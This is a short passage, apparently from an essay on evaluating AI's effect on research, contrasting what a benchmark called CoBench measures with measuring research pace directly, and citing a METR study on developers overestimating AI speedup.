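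CoBench helps assess whether a model could replace researchers, but not whether it has doubled the pace of research. Testing the pace directly would require comparing similar research projects done with and without AI. Surveys are a poor substitute, since an earlier METR study, which Todd cites, found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Comparative experiments are slow and would deprive some teams of useful tools, so a developer could wait to run them until the cautious end of the fitted range reaches the threshold.
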